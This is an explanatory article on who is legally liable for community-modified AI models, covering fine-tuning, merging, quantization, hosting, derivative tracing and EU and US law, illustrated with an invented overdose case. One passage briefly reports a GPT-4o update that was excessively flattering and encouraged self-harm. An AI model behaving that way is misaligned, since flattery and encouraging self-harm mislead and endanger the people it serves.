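# Who is legally responsible for community-made AI models: fine-tuners, model mergers and hosting platforms

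## From base model to hosted copy: the people and the kinds of responsibility

Volunteers, hobbyists and small groups make community-made AI models by altering someone else's published model. A company or research group trains a large model and puts its weights online (the weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that the model learned in training). Other people download the weights, train the model a little further, blend it with others or shrink it to fit a home computer, then upload the result, which the next person may alter in turn. Most rules about harmful products assume one maker with a name and an address. But four or five people who have never met, some known only by a username, may have worked on a popular community model. When it injures someone or breaks a rule, it is often unclear which of them is legally responsible.

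People upload and download models on websites called model hubs. Hugging Face is the largest, and Civitai is a well-known one for image models. *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the research group AI Forensics, reports that Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026. By late October, the site's *Models* page showed a count of 3,192,960. Many of these are derivatives, which are made by changing, combining or compressing existing models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day in the first seven months of 2026.

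Most models on Hugging Face are rarely downloaded. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the platform's complete download history up to August 2025 and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. A legal duty on every uploader would therefore fall largely on people whose models hardly anyone runs.

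### Five roles

The base developer does the expensive work of gathering the training data, designing the network and running the training, which for a large model takes thousands of specialised processors. The result is a set of full weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, stored at the usual 16 bits per number, that is a download of about 16 gigabytes. If anyone can download the file, the model is open-weight, and publication is then hard to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and restored the old version after outsiders found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month,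 because copies already downloaded keep working. Anyone who downloads a model can also switch off any safety filter that is separate from the weights.

A fine-tuner continues training the published model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Each example shifts the weights slightly, and the model becomes better at some task or takes on a different manner. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety protections, as Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) note in their definition of the term in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*.

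A fine-tuner uploads either a complete new set of weights, as large as the original, or an adapter, a small file that holds only the change. The common technique, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to add to them. If one layer of the model is a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, about 16.8 million in total, LoRA learns two thin tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), and the adapted layer is W + BA. Together, B and A hold 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent of the original. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* gives a real case in which the adapter takes up about 6 megabytes and the full model about 700. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the saved adapter does not contain the base model, so it does nothing until a user loads the two together. Someone who posts an adapter therefore distributes none of the base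 developer's weights.

Merging combines two or more models with the same internal layout, usually descendants of one base, weight by weight and without any training. In the simplest recipe each new weight is t × a + (1 − t) × b, where a and b are the matching weights in the two parents and t sets the mixture. With t at one half, weights of 0.30 and 0.10 become 0.20. The averaged model often keeps skills from both parents, for reasons that researchers only partly understand. Merged models have reached top places on public leaderboards, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). Merging takes only a few operations per weight, and MergeKit, a free tool introduced in *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), runs on ordinary processors with limited memory. People had already made thousands of merges with it when that paper appeared. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model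 Merging Recipes* (2024) describes the users of merging and fine-tuning as "researchers, hackers, and hobbyists alike".

"Merged" can also describe a single fine-tuned model, which causes confusion. In its documentation, the AI company Thinking Machines calls a model "merged" when the fine-tuner has combined an adapter with its base model by computing W + BA once and saving the result as full weights. This uses only one model, so it counts as fine-tuning. Below, "merging" means combining several models.

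Quantizing compresses a model so that it fits on a laptop or a phone. The quantizer rounds each weight to a coarser scale, for instance from 16 or 32 bits to about four. A guide on Mintlify to a widely used quantizing program lists an 8-billion-parameter model at 32.1 gigabytes with 32 bits per weight, 4.9 gigabytes in a popular compressed format (just under five bits per weight) and 2.9 gigabytes in the most compressed one. The model's answers usually change little, though rounding billions of weights is bound to alter some answers.

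Quantizers often have the largest audience in the chain, though their role looks the most modest. On Hugging Face's October listing, the original version of a text model called flint had 14,000 downloads, while a quantized copy from Unsloth, an account that specialises in such builds, had 178,000. Longpre and colleagues see the same pattern across the whole site. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that posts compressed copies of other people's models, had the most downloads. It had 16.4% of the total, ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 9.6%.

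The host is the company that runs the hub, and one of its jobs is to store files. Each model on Hugging Face is stored in a repository, a folder with a version history that can hold weights, documentation and code, and the public sees it as a download page. The uploader writes the page's description, called a model card, and can name the base model and licence in it. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* guide, the site classifies derivatives of a base model as fine-tunes, adapters, merges or quantized versions.

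Second, the host runs models. A hosted demo, which Hugging Face calls a Space, lets a visitor question a model on a web page without installing anything. A user normally writes the demo's program, and the company can supply the processors. Under the terms in Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU* guide, an established free account may host two such demos at no cost. A visitor who has not logged in gets two minutes of processor time a day, while a subscriber gets forty and can buy more at a dollar per ten minutes. In its *Hub documentation*, the company advises uploaders to add a demo to their model page. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine, but a demo runs on the host's, and its answers pass through whatever filter the demo's author installed. Almost none of the demos that Bouchaud and Semenzin audited had one.

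One person can fill several of these roles, and other writers' labels don't always match them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) uses "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another party's model by fine-tuning or other techniques. The term covers fine-tuners and model mergers but not a host that only stores files. Another party can provide money or equipment, and Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has separate lines for who developed, shared and funded a model, with lent computing power counted as funding.

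### Four kinds of responsibility

People who ask whether a volunteer is "liable" for a model often have four different kinds of responsibility in mind, each with its own enforcer and penalty.

Regulatory duties are owed to the public, and a government authority can enforce them, mostly with fines, even if nobody has been hurt. Under the EU AI Act, as Williams and colleagues summarise it, the provider of a general-purpose AI model (a model able to do a wide range of tasks) must give certain users information and documentation about it. Data protection law works similarly and applies to a fine-tuner whose training examples contain personal data.

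In a civil liability case, an injured person sues whoever they believe is legally responsible for the injury, usually for money. The claimant may have to show negligence, which means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. For defective products the law often imposes strict liability instead, so the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not carelessness. The difference matters a great deal to a volunteer who took reasonable care and still posted something dangerous.

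Criminal liability means prosecution by the state, which can lead to prison or a criminal record, and it normally requires knowledge or intent. EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women and domestic violence, is an example that directly concerns AI models. Bouchaud and Semenzin explain that it requires member states to criminalise producing or altering, and then making public, material that appears to show a person engaging in explicit sexual activity. The offender is the person who makes and shares the material. It is harder to determine whether the person who built the model has also committed a crime.

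The fourth kind is contractual and comes from promises between private parties. A model comes with a licence, and Stalnaker and colleagues sort the licences on Hugging Face into two broad families. Permissive licences require little more than crediting the original author, while copyleft licences require anyone who shares a modified version to do so on the same or compatible terms. Licences written specially for AI models often add limits on use, such as a ban on training competing models with the output. Uploaders also accept the hub's terms of service, and the hub usually responds to violations by removing the model or the account. Breaking a licence can also infringe copyright if the licensed material is protected, but how far copyright applies to generative AI remains unsettled.

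Each kind of responsibility is separate, so an uploader with no obligations under the AI Act can still be sued. The "provided as is, without warranty" line in most open licences may shift some risk between the uploader and the downloader. It does not limit what a regulator can do, and it does little or nothing to limit claims by injured people who never agreed to it.

### The laws

| Law | What it is for | Whom it targets | When it applies |
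|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Safety and transparency of AI models and systems; fines | Providers of general-purpose AI models; providers and professional users of AI systems | General-purpose model rules since 2 August 2025; ban on AI "nudifier" tools since 2 December 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024) | Security of software and connected devices; fines | Manufacturers; lighter duties for open-source software stewards | Duty to report exploited security holes since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
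| EU Product Liability Directive (2024) | Compensation for harm from defective products, software included, without proof of carelessness | Manufacturers; in some cases importers, distributors and online platforms | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | Duties of online intermediaries, and the hosting exemption that shields them under conditions | Hosts and platforms | Since 17 February 2024 for all services |
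| EU Directive 2024/1385 | Crimes of online abuse, including fake sexual images | People who make and share the material | National laws due by 14 June 2027 |
| US state negligence and product liability law | Compensation for injury | Careless actors; makers and sellers of products | In force; varies from state to state |
| US Section 230 (1996) | Shield for online services against claims over content that others supply | Websites and platforms | Since 1996 |
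| US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Crime of publishing intimate images without consent, AI-made ones included; removal within 48 hours of a valid request | People who publish the images; platforms | Crime since May 2025; removal duty since 19 May 2026 |

An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act or the Digital Services Act, binds people directly. Under a directive, each member state must pass its own law, so the wording that applies to a volunteer may differ between Spain and Finland. The United States has no federal counterpart to the Product Liability Directive, and an injured American sues mainly under state law, much of which judges have built up case by case.

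### Ana, Ben, Chloe and the Hub

An invented chain of people makes it possible to try each of these laws on the same facts.

A lab trains a language model with 8 billion parameters, using 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or a trillion trillion additions and multiplications. It publishes the weights for anyone to download.

Ana, a volunteer, fine-tunes the lab's model on 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one, so this is roughly seventy-five novels). She trains on the text five times, for a total of 50 million tokens, and posts the full weights. The amount matters because European Commission guidance uses a benchmark of one third of the original training compute to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider in their own right. Ana spends 200 euros a month on renting computers, and her followers donate 300 euros a month.

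Ben merges Ana's model with another one and charges nothing for the result. A company that sponsors him lends him computers, which he uses to test different mixtures before choosing one to publish. His repository holds the merged weights and a loading script, a short program that runs on the downloader's machine to start the model. The script has a security hole that could let an attacker take control of that machine.

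Chloe quantizes Ben's model so that it runs on a laptop. Paying subscribers get her compressed file first, and everyone else gets it later for free.

The Hub, a company with a site much like Hugging Face, stores all of these files and runs a public demo of Chloe's version on its own computers. A user asks the demo how much of a medicine to take, follows its wrong answer, and suffers a serious injury from the overdose. The user has never heard of Ana, Ben or Chloe, and nobody yet knows whether the error came from the lab's model or from one of the later changes.

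## Tracing a derivative and what each person changed

The injured user has seen only the Hub's demo, so anyone tracing the error has to start there and work back towards the lab. At each step, the investigator needs to find out which model the current one came from, who uploaded it and what they changed. Here, a model comes from another only if it reuses that model's weights, not if it merely shares a design or some code, which is the rule Longpre and colleagues gave their annotators.

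Six kinds of evidence can help trace a derivative: the parent model that the uploader declared, the model card, the licence, the upload history, file hashes and the weights themselves. Anyone can read the records on a model's page in a few minutes, but most of them depend on the uploader's care and honesty. Checking hashes and weights takes some computing, but they are much harder to fake.

### What the model page shows

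*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simple way to follow the parents that uploaders declare in a page's metadata. The method is to look up the named parent, then that model's parent, and so on until no new names appear.

Such an entry proves only what the uploader chose to state, because the field is optional and nobody checks it. Stalnaker and colleagues collected the records of 760,460 models in July 2024 and found a declared parent for 117,245 (15.4%). *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a separate count in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Neither figure separates models trained from scratch, which have no parent, from derivatives whose uploaders left the field empty.

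Entries that name a parent can also be wrong or ambiguous. In the 2024 data, 675 entries listed a model as its own parent, and 2,501 pointed to a model that the researchers could not identify. In 16,477 cases the uploader gave a model's name without its owner's, which is ambiguous for a name like roberta-base that forty accounts have used. If an owner renames a model, old references to it do not change.

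Where the entries do connect, they form chains, and Stalnaker and colleagues followed 53,151 of them from a base model to its last descendant. The median chain had four models, the same as the chain from the lab through Ana and Ben to Chloe, and the longest had 40. In 82.9% of chains, the owner of the last model owned none of the others.

The model card ought to explain what each person did. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that 67% had a card. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording marks them as automatically generated. Training data is the biggest gap. Only 9.9% of the models that Stalnaker and colleagues studied had even one dataset named, so Ana's card may well not identify the text she trained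 on.

If the uploader declared no parent, the model's settings file may narrow the search. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), derivatives keep on average 98.2% of the entry names in their parent's settings file, across roughly 151,000 parent-derivative pairs. A match suggests the model's family but doesn't identify its parent, since sister models will match almost as well.

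The upload history shows which account posted which files, and when. It can establish that Ana's model was public before Ben's, but not who used either account or when they did the work. Hugging Face lists every model created before 2 March 2022 under that date, so old dates can mislead. Uploaders can also replace a model's weights without changing its name. Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, on a public leaderboard where one repository could appear several times with different scores. They also had to work out by hand which version of the Mistral model some derivatives had started from. An investigator therefore needs the version that Ben downloaded, which may differ from the one on Ana's page today.

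### What hashes and weights prove

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing even one weight changes it. If the file behind the Hub's demo has the same hash as the file Chloe uploaded, the Hub ran her model unaltered. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that hashes no longer match once anyone changes the weights. They therefore cannot connect Chloe's file to Ben's.

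To establish that link, the investigator has to compare the weights. Fine-tuning and rounding move each weight only slightly, while two models trained separately from random starting points end up with unrelated weights. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that checks samples of the weights, reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that is about 15 gigabytes in full. It gave a four-bit copy of the Mistral 7B model a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. On 15 real models, it picked the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and it matched none of 107 wrong pairs. The test was small, but the gap between related and unrelated models is very wide. Ritch (2026) estimates in *Spanner* that comparing a thousand models of Ana's size with one another costs only about 30 dollars in computing, not counting downloads.

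Similar weights show shared ancestry but not which model came first. Upload dates often settle the order. When they don't, *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that uses a third model from the same family. It compares directions of change, scoring 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. Suppose two people fine-tune the same parent, and their changes are equally large and unrelated. Measured from the parent, the directions to the two children score 0. Measured from one child, the directions to the parent and to the other child score about 0.71, because both reverse that child's own changes. The model with the lower score is therefore probably the parent. Across 16 model families, this rule matched the parent declared by the uploader in 95.3% of decisions.

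Comparing weights also fails to detect a model trained from scratch to copy another model's answers, because the two models' weights are unrelated. Thakur and Khoury's score for such pairs was about 0.002. They call their result a similarity score and "not a legal determination". False accusations are also a risk. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, the analysis went offline, and Bin Adil and Aamir say no neutral party was able to rerun the numbers.

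An investigator who cannot get the weights, perhaps because they have used only a demo, can compare the models' answers instead. *Stemma* (2026) describes a method that needs only text replies from the suspect model and assumes nobody has adapted the model to evade the test. Such evidence is weaker than evidence from the weights, and *TokenPrint* (2026) does not claim that similar outputs can establish exact parentage.

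### The hardest link

Merging is the difficult case, but an investigator who has both parent models can calculate how much each contributed. If w is a weight in Ben's merge, and a and b are the corresponding weights in Ana's model and the other parent, rearranging the averaging formula gives Ana's share as t = (w − b) / (a − b). A single weight could fit by chance, so Bin Adil and Aamir's tool fits about half a million at once. For one published merge, it recovered the shares to within 0.011 of the true values.

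Without the other parent, the investigator cannot solve for t. Knowing only that a is 0.30 and w is 0.20, the investigator could choose t = 0.5, which makes b 0.10, or t = 0.8, which makes b −0.20. Every choice of t gives a different missing model, and the weights alone cannot show which one is real. Further training also makes a merge harder to identify. The tool measures how much better a mixture explains the weights than the best single parent does. An exact merge scores near 1, a merge that someone then fine-tuned about 0.4, and an ordinary fine-tune that is not a merge about 0.25.

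Suppose that Ben's page names Ana's model and leaves out the other one. The evidence then looks like this:

| Link | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Hub's demo to Chloe's file | Matching hash | Very little, if the Hub kept the file it was running that day |
| Chloe's file to Ben's merge | Weight comparison | Which version of Ben's merge she used |
| Ben's merge to Ana's model | Weight comparison, plus Ben's own statement | Her share of the mixture |
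| Ben's merge to the other parent | Weight comparison, if anyone can find that model | Who made it and what it learned |
| Ana's model to the lab's | Weight comparison; upload dates for the order | What text Ana trained on |

The link to Ben's unnamed parent model is the hardest to prove. The best evidence for it is probably outside the Hub, in Ben's recipe file or on the sponsor's computers where he tried out mixtures.

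### What a licence passes down

A model's licence can be a clue to what it was built from, since someone who posts a model under Meta's Llama 3 licence has probably built on Llama 3. Many licences written for AI models also require anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the same limits on use. According to Laufer and colleagues, Google's Gemma licence restricts sexually explicit uses and requires that everyone who receives a derivative get a copy of the agreement.

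In practice the terms often disappear. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 parent–child pairs and found that 14.98% of the children had a different licence from the parent, usually a looser one. Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains the use restrictions. Stalnaker and colleagues report a higher rate, 24% of 274,104 pairs, but their own map of the models has only 126,320 links, so 14.98% looks like the safer figure. In 19,435 of their pairs the parent had a licence and the child had none. Terms are lost more often when a model goes into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

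A new licence label does not normally cancel the old conditions, because Ben cannot grant rights he never had. Chloe could therefore break the lab's licence without having seen it. Some quantizers try to correct missing or unclear licence information. Stalnaker and colleagues describe one, TheBloke, who compressed a merged model whose creator had listed its licence only as "other". He added the Llama 2 licence files and noted that Hugging Face had no official position on how the two licences interacted.

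None of this binds the person who took the overdose. The user accepted no model licence, and at most the Hub's terms of service. If the lab's licence forbids medical use, the lab can complain that Ben or Chloe broke it, but the ban does not take away the user's right to sue. In court, the lab might cite the ban as a sign of care, while the user's lawyer might cite it as evidence that the lab foresaw the danger.

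Warranty disclaimers are just as limited. If Chloe downloads Ben's merge "as is" and it fails, the disclaimer may defeat her claim against him, but not the injured user's claim. Many legal systems limit disclaimers for bodily injury even between people who agreed to them.

Disclaimers can still affect who pays. If the user wins damages from Chloe and she asks Ben to reimburse her, Ben can point to the disclaimer, and the cost may stay with her. He would first have to show that she received it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of 4,077 models with permissive labels such as MIT lacked the licence text, which contains the disclaimer.

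### Which change caused the harm

Even a complete chain does not show whose change led to the wrong dose. Casper and colleagues warn that when a model is modified in many stages, any one person could introduce a harmful behaviour, and it becomes harder to decide who is accountable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that these changes, which the original developer does not oversee, can also weaken the model's trained safeguards.

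A merged model may inherit a fault from any of its parents, or the merge may create a fault that none of them had. Quantization can also change a model more than people may expect. On Ritch's measure of distance between models, rounding to eight bits moved a small model by 0.020, about as far as 100 steps of fine-tuning (0.018), and rounding to four bits moved it by 0.258. The distance between weights does not show which answers changed, so the investigator has to test the models.

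The test is to ask every version in the chain the user's question many times, using the demo's settings. Repetition is needed because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may give a safe dose one time and a dangerous one the next. In an invented example, the lab's model gives the dangerous dose once in 100 tries, Ana's twice, Ben's 12 times and Chloe's 15 times. Merging then added 10 of Chloe's 15 dangerous answers, or two thirds, and quantization added 3, or a fifth.

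EU compensation rules can ease the burden of proof, but in a US civil case the claimant usually has to show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause of the harm. On these numbers, the user could probably meet that standard against Ben but not against Chloe. The arithmetic is rough because it assumes that no change corrects earlier errors. A court might also treat several people as causes of the same injury.

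The investigator can reach this point without finding the other parent model in Ben's merge, because Ana's model and the merge are enough to show the jump from 2 to 12. But the test cannot show whether the missing model already gave the dangerous dose before Ben used it. If it did, its maker may share the responsibility. Otherwise, the fault came from the mixture Ben chose.

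## When donations, sponsorship or paid access make sharing commercial

Most EU product duties fall on whoever places a product on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The first step is therefore to establish whether a person's sharing was commercial, even when it is clear that their change caused the wrong dose. If Ben's sharing was not commercial, the Cyber Resilience Act imposes no duties on him over the security hole in his script, and the injured user cannot sue him under the Product Liability Directive, however careless he was and however many downloads there were. He could still face an ordinary negligence claim under national law, which does not require commercial activity.

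The Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, defines commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, whether or not the customer pays. The European Commission repeated that definition in its March 2026 draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. Authorities judge each case on its facts, including the supplier's intentions and how regularly they supply the product. That standard could worry a hobbyist who posts a new model every week, so the Cyber Resilience Act, the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act all make special allowance for free and open-source software.

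### The Cyber Resilience Act's test

The Cyber Resilience Act's test for commercial activity is in Recital 15, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the EU law. The signs it lists are charging a price for the product, charging more for technical support than it actually costs, using the software as a platform to earn money from other services, demanding personal data for purposes other than improving security or compatibility, and accepting donations that exceed the cost of making and providing the product.

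Ana looks commercial on the last of these, since her followers give her 300 euros a month and she spends 200. But the same recital excludes donations that the maker accepts without intending to make a profit. Recital 18 also excludes open-source software that its maker does not monetise, and under it authorities should ignore how the maker financed the development.

The Commission tried to settle the matter in its final guidance of 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Sources differ on whether the guidance has been formally adopted. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the text as adopted, while cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide, says formal adoption will follow once all the language versions exist.

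According to Orrick, a donation link does not by itself show an intention to make a profit, even if donations exceed costs. Donations become commercial when they are in practice a price for the product or some of its functions. The Commission's March draft describes three ways this can happen. Access to the software, its essential functions or its updates may depend on donating. Donors may receive contractual benefits or exclusive advantages "that go beyond community perks". Or the way someone organises donations may show that they want a steady profit rather than a sustainable project and fair pay for contributors. In one of the draft's examples, a publisher is considered to have placed software on the market because it shares the source code with everyone but gives ready-to-run files, regular updates and guaranteed security fixes only to donors.

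Similar rules apply to paid support. A developer who gives away a tool and separately sells optional training in how to use it stays outside the Act, but one who sells an edition of an operating system with technical assistance included falls under it. The draft is more lenient with individuals, who may bundle support with access if the price only recovers their actual costs, including reasonable living expenses.

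When someone offers both a free and a paid edition, the guidance treats them as separate products, even when the code is almost identical. The paid edition counts as being on the market. Orrick reports that, for the free edition, a company or other organisation has the lighter duties of an open-source software steward, while an individual has none.

Requiring personal data in exchange for access can also make sharing commercial. The draft's example is a free fitness app that requires users to accept targeted advertising. For models, the nearest equivalent is a download page that requires contact details. Hugging Face lets uploaders require users to share a username and email address before downloading, and an uploader who used those addresses for marketing would risk having the sharing treated as commercial.

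The source of development funding matters much less. Under the Commission's draft, grants, bug bounties, sponsorships, service contracts and paid development work do not make a project commercial if the result is open to everyone and nobody monetises it. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports the same position on sponsorship and public funding in the final text. Paid contributors who only supply code are not responsible for the software. Responsibility lies with the people who publish it and control its development and releases, and under the draft, permission to change the code does not amount to such control. A non-profit organisation can earn money directly from its software if it spends everything left after costs on its non-profit aims.

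The Commission changed little of this between March and July. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's account, lists the passages that the Commission amended or added, and the donation rules are not among them. The main change for open source is to the definition of openly shared source code. The draft required code to be publicly available, and critics feared that this would exclude normal ways of working. The final text accepts publication either "upstream", in the project the code came from, or "downstream", in the version someone built from it. Giving code only to paying customers still does not count as sharing it openly.

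That condition matters for models because most of the allowances above apply only to free and open-source software. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the software, so a model whose licence bans commercial use does not qualify. It is also unclear what counts as a model's "source code", because its weights are produced by training rather than written by a person. A volunteer whose model falls outside the definition would have to rely on the general standard in the Blue Guide, and would probably still be safe if they had no business behind them.

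### Where the three laws disagree

The Product Liability Directive does not apply to free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course ...". Under its recital 14, posting software on an open repository is not commercial in itself, but charging for it or taking personal data for unrelated purposes is. The recital does not mention donations, sponsorship or paid support. The Commission's guidance does not govern the Directive, so national courts will have to decide whether these make sharing commercial. They may well borrow from the guidance, since the Directive shares much of its wording with the law the guidance covers.

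Sponsorship may be a harder case. The Directive has no equivalent of the instruction to ignore how the maker financed the software, so a claimant could argue that a company's money made the development commercial. The volunteer could answer that the exclusion covers software developed *or* supplied non-commercially, so free supply is enough. On the wording alone, the volunteer seems to have the better argument.

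Publishing a general-purpose AI model for free does not keep its developer outside the AI Act, because recital 97 treats direct download as one way of placing a model on the market. The Act does excuse providers of open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Under recital 103, a provider loses that exemption by charging for the model or monetising it in some other way, such as through technical support, a software platform or unrelated use of personal data. Posting a model on an open repository does not count as monetising it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of these models are fairly lenient about paid support that users are free to refuse, and stricter about a model that is free for research but costs money for commercial use.

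A provider who loses the AI Act exemption therefore has more documents to write, while a volunteer who becomes commercial under the other two laws goes from no duties under them to a manufacturer's duties and strict liability.

All three laws cover ordinary sales to the public and treat the use of personal data for unrelated purposes as a form of payment. They differ in less common cases. The table assumes an open licence and public weights and code.

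| Facts | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive | AI Act's open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations exceed costs, and everyone gets the same access | Not commercial, under the guidance | No specific rule; probably not commercial | No specific rule; probably kept |
| A company pays a volunteer to build a free model | Not commercial | Open to argument | Kept, if nobody monetises the model |
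| An individual sells access and support together, only to cover costs | Not commercial, under the draft | Probably commercial, because there is a price | Probably lost |
| A charity charges for a model and spends the surplus on its aims | Not commercial | Probably commercial, because there is a price | Lost |
| A business with fewer than ten staff sells a model to another that size | Commercial | Commercial | Kept, because recital 103 spares deals between microenterprises |
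| A developer sells bare source code | Commercial | Outside the Directive, which does not treat mere source code as a product | Lost for that code |

A sale that leaves the charity outside the Cyber Resilience Act could still make it strictly liable for an injury.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

Suppose all three used open licences. Lawyers can dispute whether a file of weights is software, but Ben's loading script certainly is, and the same commercial test applies to both.

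Ana receives 100 euros a month more in donations than she spends. Anyone can download her model, so under the guidance she is not engaged in commercial activity, and a court applying the Product Liability Directive would probably agree. She should also keep the AI Act exemption despite the donations, though she needs it only if she trained the model extensively enough to become a provider.

If her donations rise to 3,000 euros a month, the surplus is 2,800 euros, or 33,600 euros a year. The draft still favours her. It counts living expenses as costs, calls for authorities to be flexible because donations rise and fall, and describes software funded only by donations as "unlikely" to be on the market. Her position would be strong if she worked on models full time. If she had a salaried job, trained one model a month in the evenings and ran fundraising campaigns with rising targets, an authority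 could more easily see a plan to make a steady profit. The draft sets no figure above which donations indicate such a plan.

Giving donors each model a week early is much riskier for Ana, because people who have not donated cannot get the current version during that week. This resembles a draft example in which a publisher reserved new releases and security updates for donors. Early access is less naturally a community perk than a thank-you on the model page or a private chat channel, because it gives donors the product itself. An authority would probably treat the donations as a price, even if they came to only 300 euros a month. Ana would be safer with 3,000 euros and open access. The models she had already shared freely with everyone would stay outside the Act, because the test applies to each product separately.

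Chloe has the weakest position. Her subscribers pay to get the compressed file first, so she has placed it on the market, provided that compressing Ben's merge makes the result her own product. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes an individual's free edition, but that rule fits two editions offered side by side, whereas Chloe releases one file twice. Orrick explains that later distribution of the same version counts as making the same product available again. On that reading, the free download is still the product she sold. The injured user would make the same argument under the Product Liability Directive, since the Hub may well have taken its copy from the free release. Chloe would have a better case if she released the file to everyone at once and sold subscribers optional help with installing it.

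Her income does not change Ana's or Ben's position. OSADL, an association that supports open-source software in industry, quotes a passage of recital 18 under which an open-source component counts as on the market only if its original maker monetises it. Similarly, the Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer who builds free software into a commercial product liable for defects in that software, rather than the volunteer who wrote it.

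Ben charges nobody, and the sponsor's loan of computers is development funding, so he remains outside the Cyber Resilience Act. It makes little difference if the sponsor also chooses what he builds. Before the guidance appeared, a reader of the Linux news site LWN asked about a user offering a donation for a particular feature. Wol (2025), in *Sidebar on the CRA, which was mentioned*, replied that such a deal was a contract and at serious risk of counting as commercial activity. The Commission's draft guidance is more lenient. In its example, a manufacturer pays an individual developer to add a feature, and the developer publishes the result for everyone. The developer has not placed the software on the market. Ben would lose that protection if the sponsor paid for a private version, or for getting each merge before everyone else.

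### Whether responsibility moves to the sponsor

A sponsor can become responsible for a model by using it, putting its name on it or controlling its release, but not just by paying for it.

If the sponsor builds Ben's merge into a product it sells, it is responsible for that product and has to check the parts it took from Ben. If the sponsor publishes the merge under its own brand in the course of business, it is the manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, even though Ben did the work. The AI Act likewise treats a company as a provider if it has a model developed and places that model on the market under its own name.

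A sponsor that controls a project without branding it is harder to classify. The draft assigns responsibility to whoever publishes the software and has primary control over its development and releases. A sponsor that chooses a project but leaves Ben to select the mixture and post it does not meet that description. A sponsor that picks the final mixture, sets the release date and runs the repository account comes close, and Ben begins to look like a paid contributor. Even then, the sponsor would have a manufacturer's duties only if it also monetised the merge. A free merge could count as monetised if it were designed to bring paying customers to the sponsor's own computing service.

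The Product Liability Directive could reach further, because its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "has a product designed or manufactured", whether or not the product carries their name. A company that ordered a specific merge from Ben could therefore count as a manufacturer if the supply was commercial. A company that only lent him computers and left the rest to him would not.

A sponsor might also become a steward, an organisation that gives sustained support to particular open-source projects intended for commercial use and helps keep them viable. The European Commission states on its open-source page that stewards cannot be fined under the Act. A single loan of computers does not look like sustained support, but years of supplying the machines Ben uses for all his work might. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had asked the Commission to exempt organisations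 that give only incidental support. Its *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) criticises the Commission for not doing so. Until the point is clear, a cautious company may prefer to give money only once.

Some organisations are willing to act as stewards. According to LF Energy's *CRA Guidance for Linux Foundation Projects*, the legal entities that host the Linux Foundation's projects will do so and will handle the reporting to authorities. This takes work off volunteers, but a steward's duties concern security, so having one would not give the person who took the overdose anyone new to sue.

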